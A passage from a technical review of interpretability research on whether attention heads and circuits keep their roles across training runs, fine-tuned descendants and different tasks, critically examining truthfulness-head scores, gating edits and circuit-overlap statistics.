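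Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of small models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights. They matched each head to whichever head in the same layer of another copy had the most similar attention pattern. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average cosine similarity of these best matches was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. These figures overstate the correspondence, because each head is matched to the best of eight candidates and two heads may share the same match. The correspondence is worst in the middle layers, where Li and colleagues found their best truthfulness head.

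Averaging the weights of two such models requires pairing up their heads first. The procedure in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) correlates the activations of every possible pair of heads and keeps the pairing with the highest total correlation. A good pairing may not always exist. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that induction heads appear in many models, but that two models with different starting weights can learn different circuits for the same arithmetic task.

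An attention head does not necessarily keep its function in models descended from the base model. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Heads that performed a function at one point sometimes performed it more weakly later, or stopped, and other heads replaced them while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Fine-tuning usually involves much less training, so fewer heads should change function.

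### Truth Scores within a lineage

Choi and colleagues score heads much as Inference-Time Intervention does, by the validation accuracy of a linear probe at the last token of an answer. Their prompts also contain a passage or picture, and the probe separates answers that fit it from made-up ones. A head's Truth Score is its probe's average accuracy over five splits.

They compared two text models with their multimodal descendants: Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-Omni. They correlated the scores of all heads, pairing heads by position.

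| Models compared | Data used for scoring | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and descendants | The same questions, or text and image versions of one dataset | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B and LLaVA models | Different datasets, with text for one and images for the other | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B | Unrelated models | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The first row is good evidence that fine-tuning preserves most of the pattern. In the second row, both the model and the data change. Scoring Vicuna itself on two text datasets would show how much the change of data contributes to the lower correlations.

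The last row shows that Vicuna's scores can't be copied to Mistral position by position. Choi and colleagues conclude from it that independently trained models do not share truthful heads, but the row is not enough to establish this. Head positions are arbitrary between such models, so a correlation by position would be near zero even if Mistral had an equivalent for every one of Vicuna's truthful heads.

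The same problem affects their comparison of weights. They measured weight drift with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the summed squared differences between two weight matrices. Average drift was about 0.03 between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants and about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. The small value is meaningful because the related models share positions and coordinates, but the large one would arise even between two models that compute the same function but store their heads in different orders. Within the Vicuna lineage, the weights drifted mostly in the early layers, and Choi and colleagues give this as the reason truthful heads in later layers survive. A more direct check would test whether the heads whose weights changed most also had the largest changes in score.

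It is also unclear whether the probes detect faithfulness. In the HaluEval examples that Choi and colleagues print, the right answer is a name and the made-up one is a full sentence ending in a period. A probe at the last token could learn that difference instead. PhD avoids this problem because its answers are just "yes" or "no", and the first row includes comparisons on PhD.

It is also unclear whether each score belongs to a single head. According to the appendix, Choi and colleagues took the activations after the matrix that projects them into the residual stream, then split the result into one block per head. The outputs of all heads are mixed by then, so block 14 contains contributions from every head in the layer. Inference-Time Intervention reads each head before this step. If the code follows the description, the study shows that the parts of a layer's output that carry the signal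 are preserved within a lineage, which is weaker evidence about individual heads.

Attention maps suggest that the scores do track something about heads. In LLaVA-1.5, the three heads with the highest Vicuna scores attended to the part of the image the question was about, while the maps for the bottom three showed stripes that barely changed with the question. However, the low-scoring heads are mostly in the earliest layers, where many heads may behave this way whatever their score.

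### Gating heads with the base model's scores

Choi and colleagues used the scores in an edit called TruthProbe, which multiplies each head's output o by a gate g:

o ← g · o, where g = 1 + λ · norm(S)

Here S is the Truth Score and λ sets the strength. For HaluEval and image captions, norm(S) is the score minus the average of its layer. With λ = 6, a head whose probe is five points more accurate than its layer's average gets a gate of 1.3, and one that is five points less accurate gets 0.7. For POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, norm(S) rescales the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1. Every gate then lies between 1 and 1 + λ, so no head is weakened.

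On HaluEval, the model judges whether an answer is right or made up. The study reports precision and recall for one of the two labels, called "positive" here. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures, assuming both kinds of answer are equally common. This assumption reproduces the reported accuracies.

| Model | Source of the scores | Accuracy | Recall | False positives | Share of "positive" answers |
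|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | No gate | 38.9% | 9.4% | 32% | 21% |
| Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-7B | 38.5% | 25.3% | 48% | 37% |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama 2-7B (its base) | 48.5% | 68.8% | 72% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No gate | 34.9% | 12.7% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B (its base) | 37.4% | 13.1% | 38% | 26% |

The gate raises Vicuna's score from 38.9% to 48.5%, still below the 50% it would get by guessing or always answering "positive". Choi and colleagues nevertheless present the rise as a clear gain in truthfulness. Unedited Vicuna tends to choose the wrong label, so reversing all its answers would give 61%. With the gate, it still says "positive" slightly more often when it should not (72%) than when it should (69%), so it shows no ability to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

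Much of the gain could come from a greater tendency to answer "positive". If Vicuna answered "positive" to 63% of the questions regardless of their content and answered the rest as before, its share of "positive" answers would rise from 21% to 70%, as it did with the gate. Its accuracy would reach 45.8%, which would account for about seven of the 9.6 points gained. Qwen3-8B, gated with its own scores, changed similarly, with accuracy rising from 41.6% to 48.9% and recall from 20.7% to 72.6%.

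The comparison between Vicuna's two sets of scores is also hard to explain by simple inheritance. If Vicuna inherited its truthful heads from Llama 2, the scores from either model should work about equally well, but Llama 2's scores do ten points better. The gap may come more from the strength setting than from the scores, since λ was 6.0 for Llama 2's scores and 4.5 for Vicuna's own. Choi and colleagues chose λ on 20% of the full dataset. The 292 examples they used for probing and the 9,708 they used for testing add up to all 10,000 questions, so the tuning questions apparently overlap with the test.

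The clearest sign of better judgment on HaluEval is Qwen2.5-7B's 58.9% with its own scores from the larger sample, although it answered "positive" to more than 80% of the questions in that setting. This result supports the gating method but involves no transfer between models.

The multimodal models start from much better baselines, so their results are easier to interpret. The table shows accuracy on the POPE questions that use COCO photographs, and CHAIR, the share of 500 image captions that mention an object not in the picture. A lower CHAIR score is better.

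| Model | POPE, no gate | POPE, base scores | POPE, own scores | Captions, no gate | Captions, base scores | Captions, own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.9% | 86.7% | 86.8% | 23.0% | 17.4% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 87.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 13.4% | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct | 87.6% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Omni | 85.1% | 87.3% | 87.1% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

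On POPE, base scores and own scores give nearly the same accuracy, as inheritance predicts. Most gains are only about half a point, though, and LLaVA-1.5 gets slightly worse. The gate mainly makes the models answer "yes" more often. In LLaVA-NeXT, the share of present objects that the model recognized rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, while false "yes" answers rose by about one point, so the small gain is real but comes partly from a lower threshold for answering "yes".

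The caption results look stronger. LLaVA-1.5 produced 28 fewer faulty captions out of 500 with Vicuna's scores. But a caption that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to mention a wrong one, and CHAIR does not correct for this. The figures are also unstable. The one-point gain above disappears in a second table, which gives Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct 13.2% with base scores and 13.0% without a gate.

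In a medical test, scores from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, computed on the same kind of general HaluEval examples, raised the accuracy of its descendant LLaVA-Med on 500 questions about CT scans from 48.8% to 55.0%. That is 31 more correct answers, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The result is promising for reusing scores in a field with little labeled data, but it comes from one subset of one benchmark, without a comparison gate.

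Only one control tests whether the scores matter, and it covers only the two LLaVA models on POPE. Choi and colleagues replaced λ · norm(S) with random values between −1 and 1, which gives gates from 0 to 2. Accuracy on the COCO questions fell from 86.9% to 86.1% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 87.7% to 87.1% in LLaVA-NeXT. TruthProbe's own gates for these models never go above 1.3, so the random gates changed the heads' outputs far more. Since accuracy still fell by less than a point, POPE accuracy evidently depends little on how strongly each head's output is scaled.

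Choi and colleagues did not test gates made from shuffled scores, which would keep the same values but assign them to random heads. Nor did they test another family's scores, although Mistral's would fit Vicuna directly because the two models have the same layout of heads. If Mistral's scores improved LLaVA-1.5's captions as much as Vicuna's did, the gain would not come from inheritance. For POPE, another useful control would be a gate that strengthens every head equally, because the rescaled scores strengthen nearly all of them.

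### Aligning the probes of two families

Choi and colleagues also tested whether Vicuna and Mistral have similar truthful heads in different coordinates. Each model has 1,024 probes, each a vector of 128 weights. They computed the single rotation that best aligns one model's probe vectors with the other's (an orthogonal Procrustes alignment), ran the rotated probes on the second model's activations, and correlated the resulting head scores with that model's own. The correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31. They conclude that the families partly share context-truthfulness but represent it differently.

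This rise is weak evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The rotation has 8,128 free parameters, and the researchers fitted it to the second model's probes. For 1,024 pairs of random vectors in 128 dimensions, the best rotation produces an average cosine similarity of about 0.30. Even meaningless probes would therefore point partly in the directions that work in the second model, and they would work best in the heads where its own probes do. The correlation should rise somewhat even if the two families had nothing in common.

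The alignment also matches heads by position, so it pairs head 14 of layer 12 in Vicuna with an unrelated Mistral head. A stronger version would pair heads by behavior, as Bali and colleagues did, then fit the rotation on half of the pairs and test it on the other half, with a shuffled pairing as the baseline.

### Heads that keep their job

Better evidence for inheritance comes from studies of what heads do. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that receive the head's strongest attention as the model writes them. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on longer texts, chat versions, and a mixture-of-experts version, in which each layer has several alternative feed-forward networks.

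Retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between base models and their variants and below 0.1 between families. Between 45% and 73% of the heads in each model never copy anything and score zero, so the correlation depends largely on the few high-scoring heads and is more informative about them than a correlation of Truth Scores. Every family had retrieval heads, usually 3% to 6% of the total, but in different positions. The near-zero correlation between Vicuna and Mistral should likewise be read as a difference in the positions of the heads, not as a sign that either model lacks them. Removing the top 50 or so retrieval heads from a model lowered its score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50, while removing random heads did much less damage.

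Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether an entire circuit carries over from a base model to fine-tuned models. In their task, the model reads seven statements about which object is in which box, such as "The apple is in Box F", and must then complete "Box F contains the". They found 72 heads in LLaMA-7B that are enough for the task when average activations replace the output of all other heads. They then kept the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B.

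| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, LLaMA-7B's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. In the arithmetic models, the inherited heads alone are more accurate than all of LLaMA-7B's heads together, so training improved how they work. Prakash and colleagues also patched activations from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B, which raised its accuracy. That would be unlikely if fine-tuning had changed the heads' coordinates much.

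### Heads that join after further training

The inherited circuit is only part of the circuit in the arithmetic models. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits directly in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found 175 heads in each, roughly a superset of the original 72. If the larger set contains all 72, they make up only 41% of it, so a developer who reused the base model's set would pick heads that still matter but miss more than half of the current circuit.

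Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, studied a harder case, arithmetic tasks that the models did badly before fine-tuning. They traced the circuit for each task, which consists of the components that matter (heads and feed-forward networks) and the important connections between them. In the three tasks they compared, connections changed two to three times as much as components, relative to their starting numbers. Part of that difference is automatic, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. The new components were mostly in the middle and later layers.

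*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) makes the strongest claim of change. It compares Qwen models with versions trained to reason at length, either on another model's reasoning (distillation and supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning. After distillation, about two-thirds of the base model's circuit heads remained active, and many new heads joined them. Supervised fine-tuning also added many heads, most of which stayed. During reinforcement learning, heads entered and left the circuit throughout training, and few new heads remained at the end.

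Different prompts may account for some of these new heads. The tracing method contrasts two texts, and Park, Jeong and Kang used the opening of each model's own kind of answer as the normal text, so the base and reasoning circuits were traced on different text. Without a repeated run on one model, it is also unclear how many heads noise alone would add or remove.

Removing the new heads gave mixed results. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, it lowered the score on the AIME mathematics exam from 30.0% to 26.6% for 2024 and from 26.6% to 16.6% for 2025. Each exam set has 30 problems, so the model solved one fewer problem on the 2024 set and three fewer on the 2025 set. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing the new heads raised the 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. Removing about ten of the heads added by supervised fine-tuning lowered scores much more, often to nearly zero.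 But such a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the heads were specific to reasoning, since removing heads from a trivia circuit reduced the smaller distilled model's scores to zero on all four benchmarks.

### The same heads with different behavior

Even when the heads stay the same, the behavior they support can change a lot. Pandere and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as that a footballer plays basketball, and measured how often the models repeated it instead of the fact they had learned. Base models did so in 65% to 87% of cases and their instruction-tuned versions in 22% to 37%, although the two versions shared most of their ten most important heads. The connections between components overlapped less than the heads did, with Jaccard indices of 0.39 to 0.61.

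The shared heads still had a causal role. Suppressing the five heads that most favored the prompt lowered the rate of following it by 31 to 83 points in the base models. The rate fell less in the instruction-tuned models because they rarely followed the prompt to begin with. Suppressing random heads from the later layers changed almost nothing. Pandere and colleagues expect tools built on a base model to transfer directly to its tuned version. Reusing the same heads seems reasonable on this evidence, but the strength of an edit probably needs adjusting when the starting behavior differs this much.

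Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, come closest to testing whether a head set works in a related model. They studied models that abandon a correct answer because of a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three instruction-tuned models, restoring eight heads to the activations they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches on held-out questions, compared with at most 8% for random heads. They also fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without hints, and it began to give in to hints when prompted in the chat format. Restoring the eight heads they had selected in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the fine-tuned model's switches, compared with at most 3% for random heads. Heads chosen in one descendant of the base model therefore worked in another without a new selection.

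Four of the six base models that Gupta and colleagues tested answered almost no questions correctly in chat format, but base models often gave in to hints in plain text. Someone who scores a base model's heads on chat prompts may therefore measure its trouble with the format and wrongly conclude that the useful heads appeared during tuning.

Gupta and colleagues found that copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a tuned model barely changed how often it gave in. For two models, they then compared the checkpoints before and after the last stage of training, which used reinforcement learning and made the hints more effective. Running each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the heads that read the hint, moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Much of the change therefore comes from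 earlier layers, which alter what the inherited heads receive. A gate multiplies a head's output, so the same gate can have a different effect in a descendant even if the head's weights have hardly changed.

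## What high overlap shows about shared circuitry

When many of the same attention heads are selected for two tasks, researchers often conclude that those heads do the same job in both, and so the model solves both tasks in the same way. If they are right, a researcher who understands how the model handles one task can predict where it will fail on the other.

High overlap shows only that the tasks select the same heads. Showing that the heads do the same job takes experiments on both tasks. Even then, the tasks may not share the rest of their circuitry, because some jobs are so general that many tasks need them. For example, a head that copies a word from the prompt into the answer is useful for any question whose answer appears in the prompt, but two such tasks can choose the word to copy in completely different ways.

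### A repair in GPT-2 Medium

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Merullo and colleagues' comparison of two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. In indirect-object identification, the prompt says that Matthew and Robert were together and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model should name Matthew. In Colored Objects, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one of them.

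Both circuits were traced with path patching, which lets the change in a head's output reach only one chosen later part of the model. Working backward from the answer revealed three steps in each task.

| Step | Sentence task | Color task |
|---|---|---|
| Find a repeated word | Heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice | Mostly the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs in both the list and the question |
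| Pass on the result | Three "inhibition" heads signal which name to ignore | Three "content gatherer" heads signal which object the question is about |
| Copy the answer | "Mover" heads copy the remaining name | Mostly the same mover heads copy the object's color |

The sentence task also uses a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of the word it attends to, here "Robert". The two tasks share 25 of the 32 heads used in either one (78%), while two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. The shared heads also behave alike. In both tasks, the more a mover head attends to a name or color, the more it raises that word's score.

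On the color task, GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three listed colors but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the three inhibition heads are active on this task too, but they spread their attention over all the colors instead of focusing on the wrong ones. The negative mover head mostly attends to the first token of the prompt and has little effect. When the researchers forced all four heads to split their attention evenly between the two wrong colors, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

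The repair also affected the mover heads as the sentence circuit predicts. If the inhibition heads control what the mover heads ignore, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colors after the repair. Their attention to those colors fell by 8.7% on average, their attention to the right color rose by 2.7%, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

Merullo and colleagues had to know the wrong colors to direct the heads to them, so the repair is an experiment and not a usable edit. Correcting the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because lowering the scores of two of the three possible answers leaves the right one. Correcting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, which is better evidence because these heads work mainly through the mover heads. One inhibition head also directly lowers the scores of the words it attends to, though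 they judge this effect too small to explain the gain. They did not report a control in which other heads from the same layers attended to the wrong colors.

The repair is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78% overlap. The four repaired heads count as unshared because path patching found them useful only for the sentence task. But they could do their usual job on the color task once they attended to the right words, so the 78% understates how much of the circuit both tasks can use.

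Merullo and colleagues chose the color task because its solution looked similar to that of the sentence task, so the 78% overlap is weak evidence of how much two arbitrary tasks share. They also traced circuits for two less similar tasks, completing a range of years (such as a war that lasted from 1732 to 17-something) and naming a country's capital. The color task shares four of the 18 components in the circuit for years, and four of the 16 components in the circuit for capitals also appear in the other two tasks. These overlaps are 22% of the years circuit and 25% of the capitals circuit, but as Jaccard indices they would be only about 0.1, compared with 0.78 for the sentence and color tasks.

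The capitals task also shows that shared heads can do the same job in different mechanisms. Of the seven heads that write the capital into the answer, four are mover heads that also copy information in the sentence and color tasks. But the capital is not in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it. The early feed-forward networks (MLP blocks) do much of this by building up a representation of the country, and most of what makes the task different happens before the shared heads act.

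### Six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani's May 2026 study tests whether overlap distinguishes related tasks from unrelated ones. The six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the sentence task, a multiple-choice version of the color task, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, the set of science questions. As before, a task's circuit consists of the heads and MLP blocks selected for at least half of its examples. This study selects the top 10% for each example.

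The circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 with the scoring method EAP-IG and about 0.38 with RelP. Addition and science questions have little in common, so high overlap here is weak evidence of a shared algorithm.

The researchers then set the outputs of each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out questions per task. The specificity gap for task A is

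gap(A) = (drop on A from ablating A's circuit) − (average drop on A from ablating the other five circuits)

A gap near zero means that another task's circuit matters to task A about as much as A's own. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. For circuits built from individual MLP neurons instead, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points, so the test can detect task-specific circuits. Replacing the components' outputs with average activations instead of zeros gave similar results.

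The models differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The overlap in the table below is calculated from the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report.

| Model | Overlap between tasks (Jaccard, EAP-IG) | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.81 | 1.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.38 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
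| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 | 2.7 | −1.0 |

The two Gemma models raise the average overlap to 0.56 and account for nearly all of the 5.4-point gap under RelP. Both patterns probably depend on how many MLP blocks the circuits contain.

### How much of the overlap comes from attention heads

Circuits in Gemma 2 2B include most of its 26 MLP blocks, so they must overlap. The reported circuit sizes and percentages give the following counts under EAP-IG.

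| Task | MLP blocks in the circuit | Attention heads in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24 | 0 |
| ARC, hard questions | 19 | 4 |
| ARC, easy questions | 22 | 1 |
| Logical expressions | 21 | 1 |
| Sentence task | 21 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice colors | 23 | 2 |

The addition and color circuits, for example, must share at least 24 + 23 − 26 = 21 blocks. Averaged over all 15 pairs of tasks, the forced minimum is about 17 shared blocks, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.6. If each circuit kept its size but its blocks were random, pairs would share 18 on average, for an index of 0.64. The actual circuits share 20 blocks and have an index of 0.77. Only about two of those 20 are therefore beyond the overlap expected from circuit size alone.

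The overlap is highest in the Gemma 2 models, where the circuits for logical expressions and for the sentence task are identical. This is likely because both circuits contain nearly all the MLP blocks and almost nothing else, not because the models work out whether "true and (false or true)" is true in the same way as they work out who received a ring.

The ablations have the same problem. Removing any of these circuits from Gemma 2 2B disables 19 to 24 of its 26 MLP blocks, so performance on nearly any task should drop. The matched random sets that Li and Subramani ablate for comparison do not help, because they must share no components with the circuit, and the addition circuit leaves only two MLP blocks to draw from.

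The RelP results fit this explanation. RelP's circuits in the two Gemma models contain 4 to 13 of the 26 MLP blocks, and the specificity gap is 13 to 14 points. In the other three models, RelP's circuits contain more than half of the MLP blocks for five of the six tasks, and the gap is close to zero. Five models are too few to prove it, but the pattern suggests that circuits look interchangeable mainly when ablating them disables most of the model's MLP blocks.

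Llama-3.2-3B, which has 672 attention heads, is a better place to look for shared heads because most components of its circuits are heads. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of all six tasks share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and only three are heads, although each circuit contains 29 to 46 heads. Every ablation in this model therefore disables at least half of its 28 MLP blocks, which may explain why the gap is near zero even though the circuits overlap much less than Gemma's.

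In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for two of the six tasks share 30 components on average. At most 17 or 18 of these can be MLP blocks, because the smaller circuit of a pair often contains only 16 to 20 MLP blocks. The two circuits must therefore share at least 12 or 13 heads on average, compared with about two expected by chance. This is about a third of the 38 heads in a typical circuit. That fraction is close to the upper limit that Yin and colleagues found for LoFiT's head sets, although the two studies selected heads very differently.

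Li and Subramani examined where the three common heads attend from the last token, using 16 prompts per task. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text, whatever the prompt contains. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt, where it attends to the digits in addition, the true and false values in logical expressions, and the names in the sentence task. The third divides its attention between the opening marker and the body, and in the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.

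Whether a head does the same job in two tasks depends on how broadly the job is described. The head that attends to digits, truth values and names does the same job in every task if that job is "attend to the words that matter", but its job differs if it is defined by what the head sends on, which is a digit in one case and a name in the other. Broader descriptions make shared roles easier to find, but those roles explain less about how the model solves either task.

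Li and Subramani also ablated the components shared by two circuits separately from those unique to each. For this test, they kept only components that appeared in the circuit of every example. Removing the shared components did the most damage on five of the six tasks. The exception was addition, where removing the components unique to its circuit reduced its accuracy by 95% and that of the other tasks by 25% on average. For the other five tasks, removing the components unique to a task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself. None of these tests ablated attention heads alone, so they don't show whether the heads in one task's circuit are interchangeable with those in another's. The problem with MLP blocks doesn't affect the 78% figure from GPT-2 Medium, which counts only heads.

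In neuron-level circuits, the easy and hard science questions overlap most, with indices of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeds 0.19. One might expect this if overlap reflected related processing. But neuron circuits are unstable within a task. The neurons that recur in at least half of the examples make up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Li and Subramani suggest that a head or MLP block can carry several unrelated signals at once, because models represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, two tasks can rely on the same head but use different signals in it.

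### Running one task's circuit on another task

Ablation shows whether a task needs a component, but it can't distinguish between tasks that all need the same one. A stricter test keeps only the circuit for task A, replaces all other activations in the model with uninformative ones, and tests the model on task B. If A's circuit solves B, the two tasks share more than a component they both need.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, ran this test on GPT-2 Small. The model had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months that appeared among other words, such as a list of people and their birth months. They found each circuit by removing components one at a time and keeping those whose removal lowered performance below 80% of the full model's. They measured performance by how strongly the model preferred the next member of the sequence to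 the last one shown.

| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Sentence task | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The control, in the last row, is the circuit for the sentence task, which fails on all three sequences even though it contains all 12 MLP blocks and 26 heads. So the MLP blocks alone don't explain why one sequence circuit can do another's task, and the heads must matter too. A single unrelated circuit is a limited control, but it addresses the weakness in Li and Subramani's ablations.

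The upper rows show that the circuits overlap but are not identical. The number-word circuit works on all three tasks and contains all but one head of the numeral circuit. The month circuit does much worse on the two number tasks than the circuits found for those tasks. As with LoFiT's swaps, an overlap figure would not show this asymmetry.

Four heads are important in all three circuits. One of them, in layer 9, promotes the next numeral in 87% of cases when given a numeral between 1 and 97, compared with about 3% for the average head, so Lan and colleagues identify it as a "successor" head. But given "August", it promotes words such as "ninth" and "eighth" instead of "September". It seems to track position in an order in both cases, so it may do the same job for numerals and months, but some other component must turn that position into a month. The MLP block in the same layer is a likely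 candidate, because the model usually doesn't favor the right answer before that block.

In Llama-2-7B, Lan and colleagues again found a few important heads common to the three tasks, with attention patterns similar to those in GPT-2 Small. Each task's full set contains about 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads, and 16 heads are in all three sets. Three random sets of that size would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is good evidence of some shared circuitry. But about four fifths of each set is outside the overlap, even though the tasks are very similar.

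They also ablated these sets on other problems. Removing any one of the three made the model fail on 92% to 100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, while removing 100 random heads made it fail on 20% to 33%. They take this as a sign that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. However, the prompts all involve numbers, dates or sequences, so the result can't show whether the same heads are also essential for other tasks, such as answering geography questions. This matters because heads that copy words also serve tasks with no numbers in them, such as the capital-city task of Merullo and colleagues.

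In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) studied tasks whose relations to one another are known in advance. They trained a small model of about 58 million parameters to carry out ten string edits, such as copying a string, reversing it, or swapping its first and last symbols. For each edit, they learned which individual numbers in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules are necessary, and replaced the rest with average values. Their circuits are therefore finer-grained than sets of heads.

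Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.20 to 0.30. Some of this overlap may be chance, because the circuits are large. The largest keeps 39% of all activations, and two random sets of that size would have an index of 0.24. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had higher indices of 0.36 to 0.42, as one would expect, since all three rearrange symbols. But they did worse on other tasks than the other circuits did. The swap circuit got only 27% of reversals right, compared with 96% for the reversal circuit, while the circuit for repeating a string solved 90% of copying problems.

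Thus, even in a model where overlap and performance are both easy to measure, two circuits could overlap heavily and still fail at each other's tasks. Rearranging symbols probably requires some common processing, such as keeping track of positions, but each edit needs a different arrangement at the end. A circuit that does the common processing but lacks another edit's last step fails on that edit almost completely.

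The scoring method can hide such a failure. Mondorf and colleagues scored how closely each circuit's predictions matched the full model's, from 0 to 1. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 over all output symbols, but 0.01 on the symbols for which copying and swapping give different answers. Swapping changes only the first and last symbols, so a circuit that only copies still gets credit for the symbols in between.

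They also combined pairs of circuits, keeping every activation that belongs to either one. Neither the circuit for repeating nor the one for reversing can solve "echo", which repeats only the last symbol, but the two together solved 78% of echo problems. This suggests that the model assembles its edits from reusable parts. However, the combined circuit also contains more of the model, and the full model solves more than 95% of echo problems, so some of the gain may come from size alone. Adding as many random activations to the repeat circuit as the reverse circuit adds would show how much.

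### Reuse as a sign of generalization

Li and Subramani reply to their own criticism, which treats overlap as a defect and so assumes that each task should have its own circuit. Models may instead develop general operations and apply them to whatever task comes up, which could be part of why they generalize. For instance, a model can probably learn a new task from examples in the prompt because it can apply the same operations for finding and linking information in an unfamiliar text. On this view, the components that all tasks share deserve study in their own right.

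The GPT-2 repair fits this view well, since heads that detect repeats and copy words served two tasks with no obvious connection. On this view, though, high overlap shows only that two tasks use general operations that unrelated tasks may also use, not that those two tasks in particular share a mechanism. A developer would still need to know which of a task's heads do general work and which ones distinguish it from other tasks.

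Reuse can also be high for reasons unrelated to generalization. Li and Subramani followed the small open model OLMo-2-1B through its training and measured how much of each example's circuit recurs in at least 95% of the examples of the same task. This share peaked at 44% to 67%, depending on the task, in the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. Accuracy on addition, the science questions and the color task stayed near chance for most of training. The study measures reuse across examples of one task, not across tasks, but it shows that a model can rely on the same components for nearly every input before it can do the task.

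How much this overlap matters for editing depends on the type of edit. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to methods such as Inference-Time Intervention, which shift activations along a chosen direction instead of removing whole components. Setting a head to zero removes every signal it carries, while a shift can target one signal and leave the others mostly unchanged, as with the separate truthfulness and sycophancy edits in Gemma-3-4B.

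## What low overlap shows about separate circuitry

Yin and colleagues took the mild overlap between their three tasks as a sign that no single set of heads is best for all of them. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the model handles the tasks with separate circuitry, so that a developer could edit one behavior without disturbing another. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The selected heads are the ones the model uses to produce the behavior.
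2. Selection is reliable, so another sound method would pick about the same heads.
3. If two behaviors depend on different heads, they come from different mechanisms.

### Where an edit works and what the model uses

Neither probe accuracy nor LoFiT's scaling norm measures how much the model uses a head. A probe can read information that the model ignores, and the scaling norm measures how far training changes a head's output. A head that already does its part of a task well needs little change, so it can score near zero even if the model depends on it. A head that interferes with the task can score high because training reduces its output. The heads LoFiT selects may therefore include some that harm the task and leave out some that the task needs.

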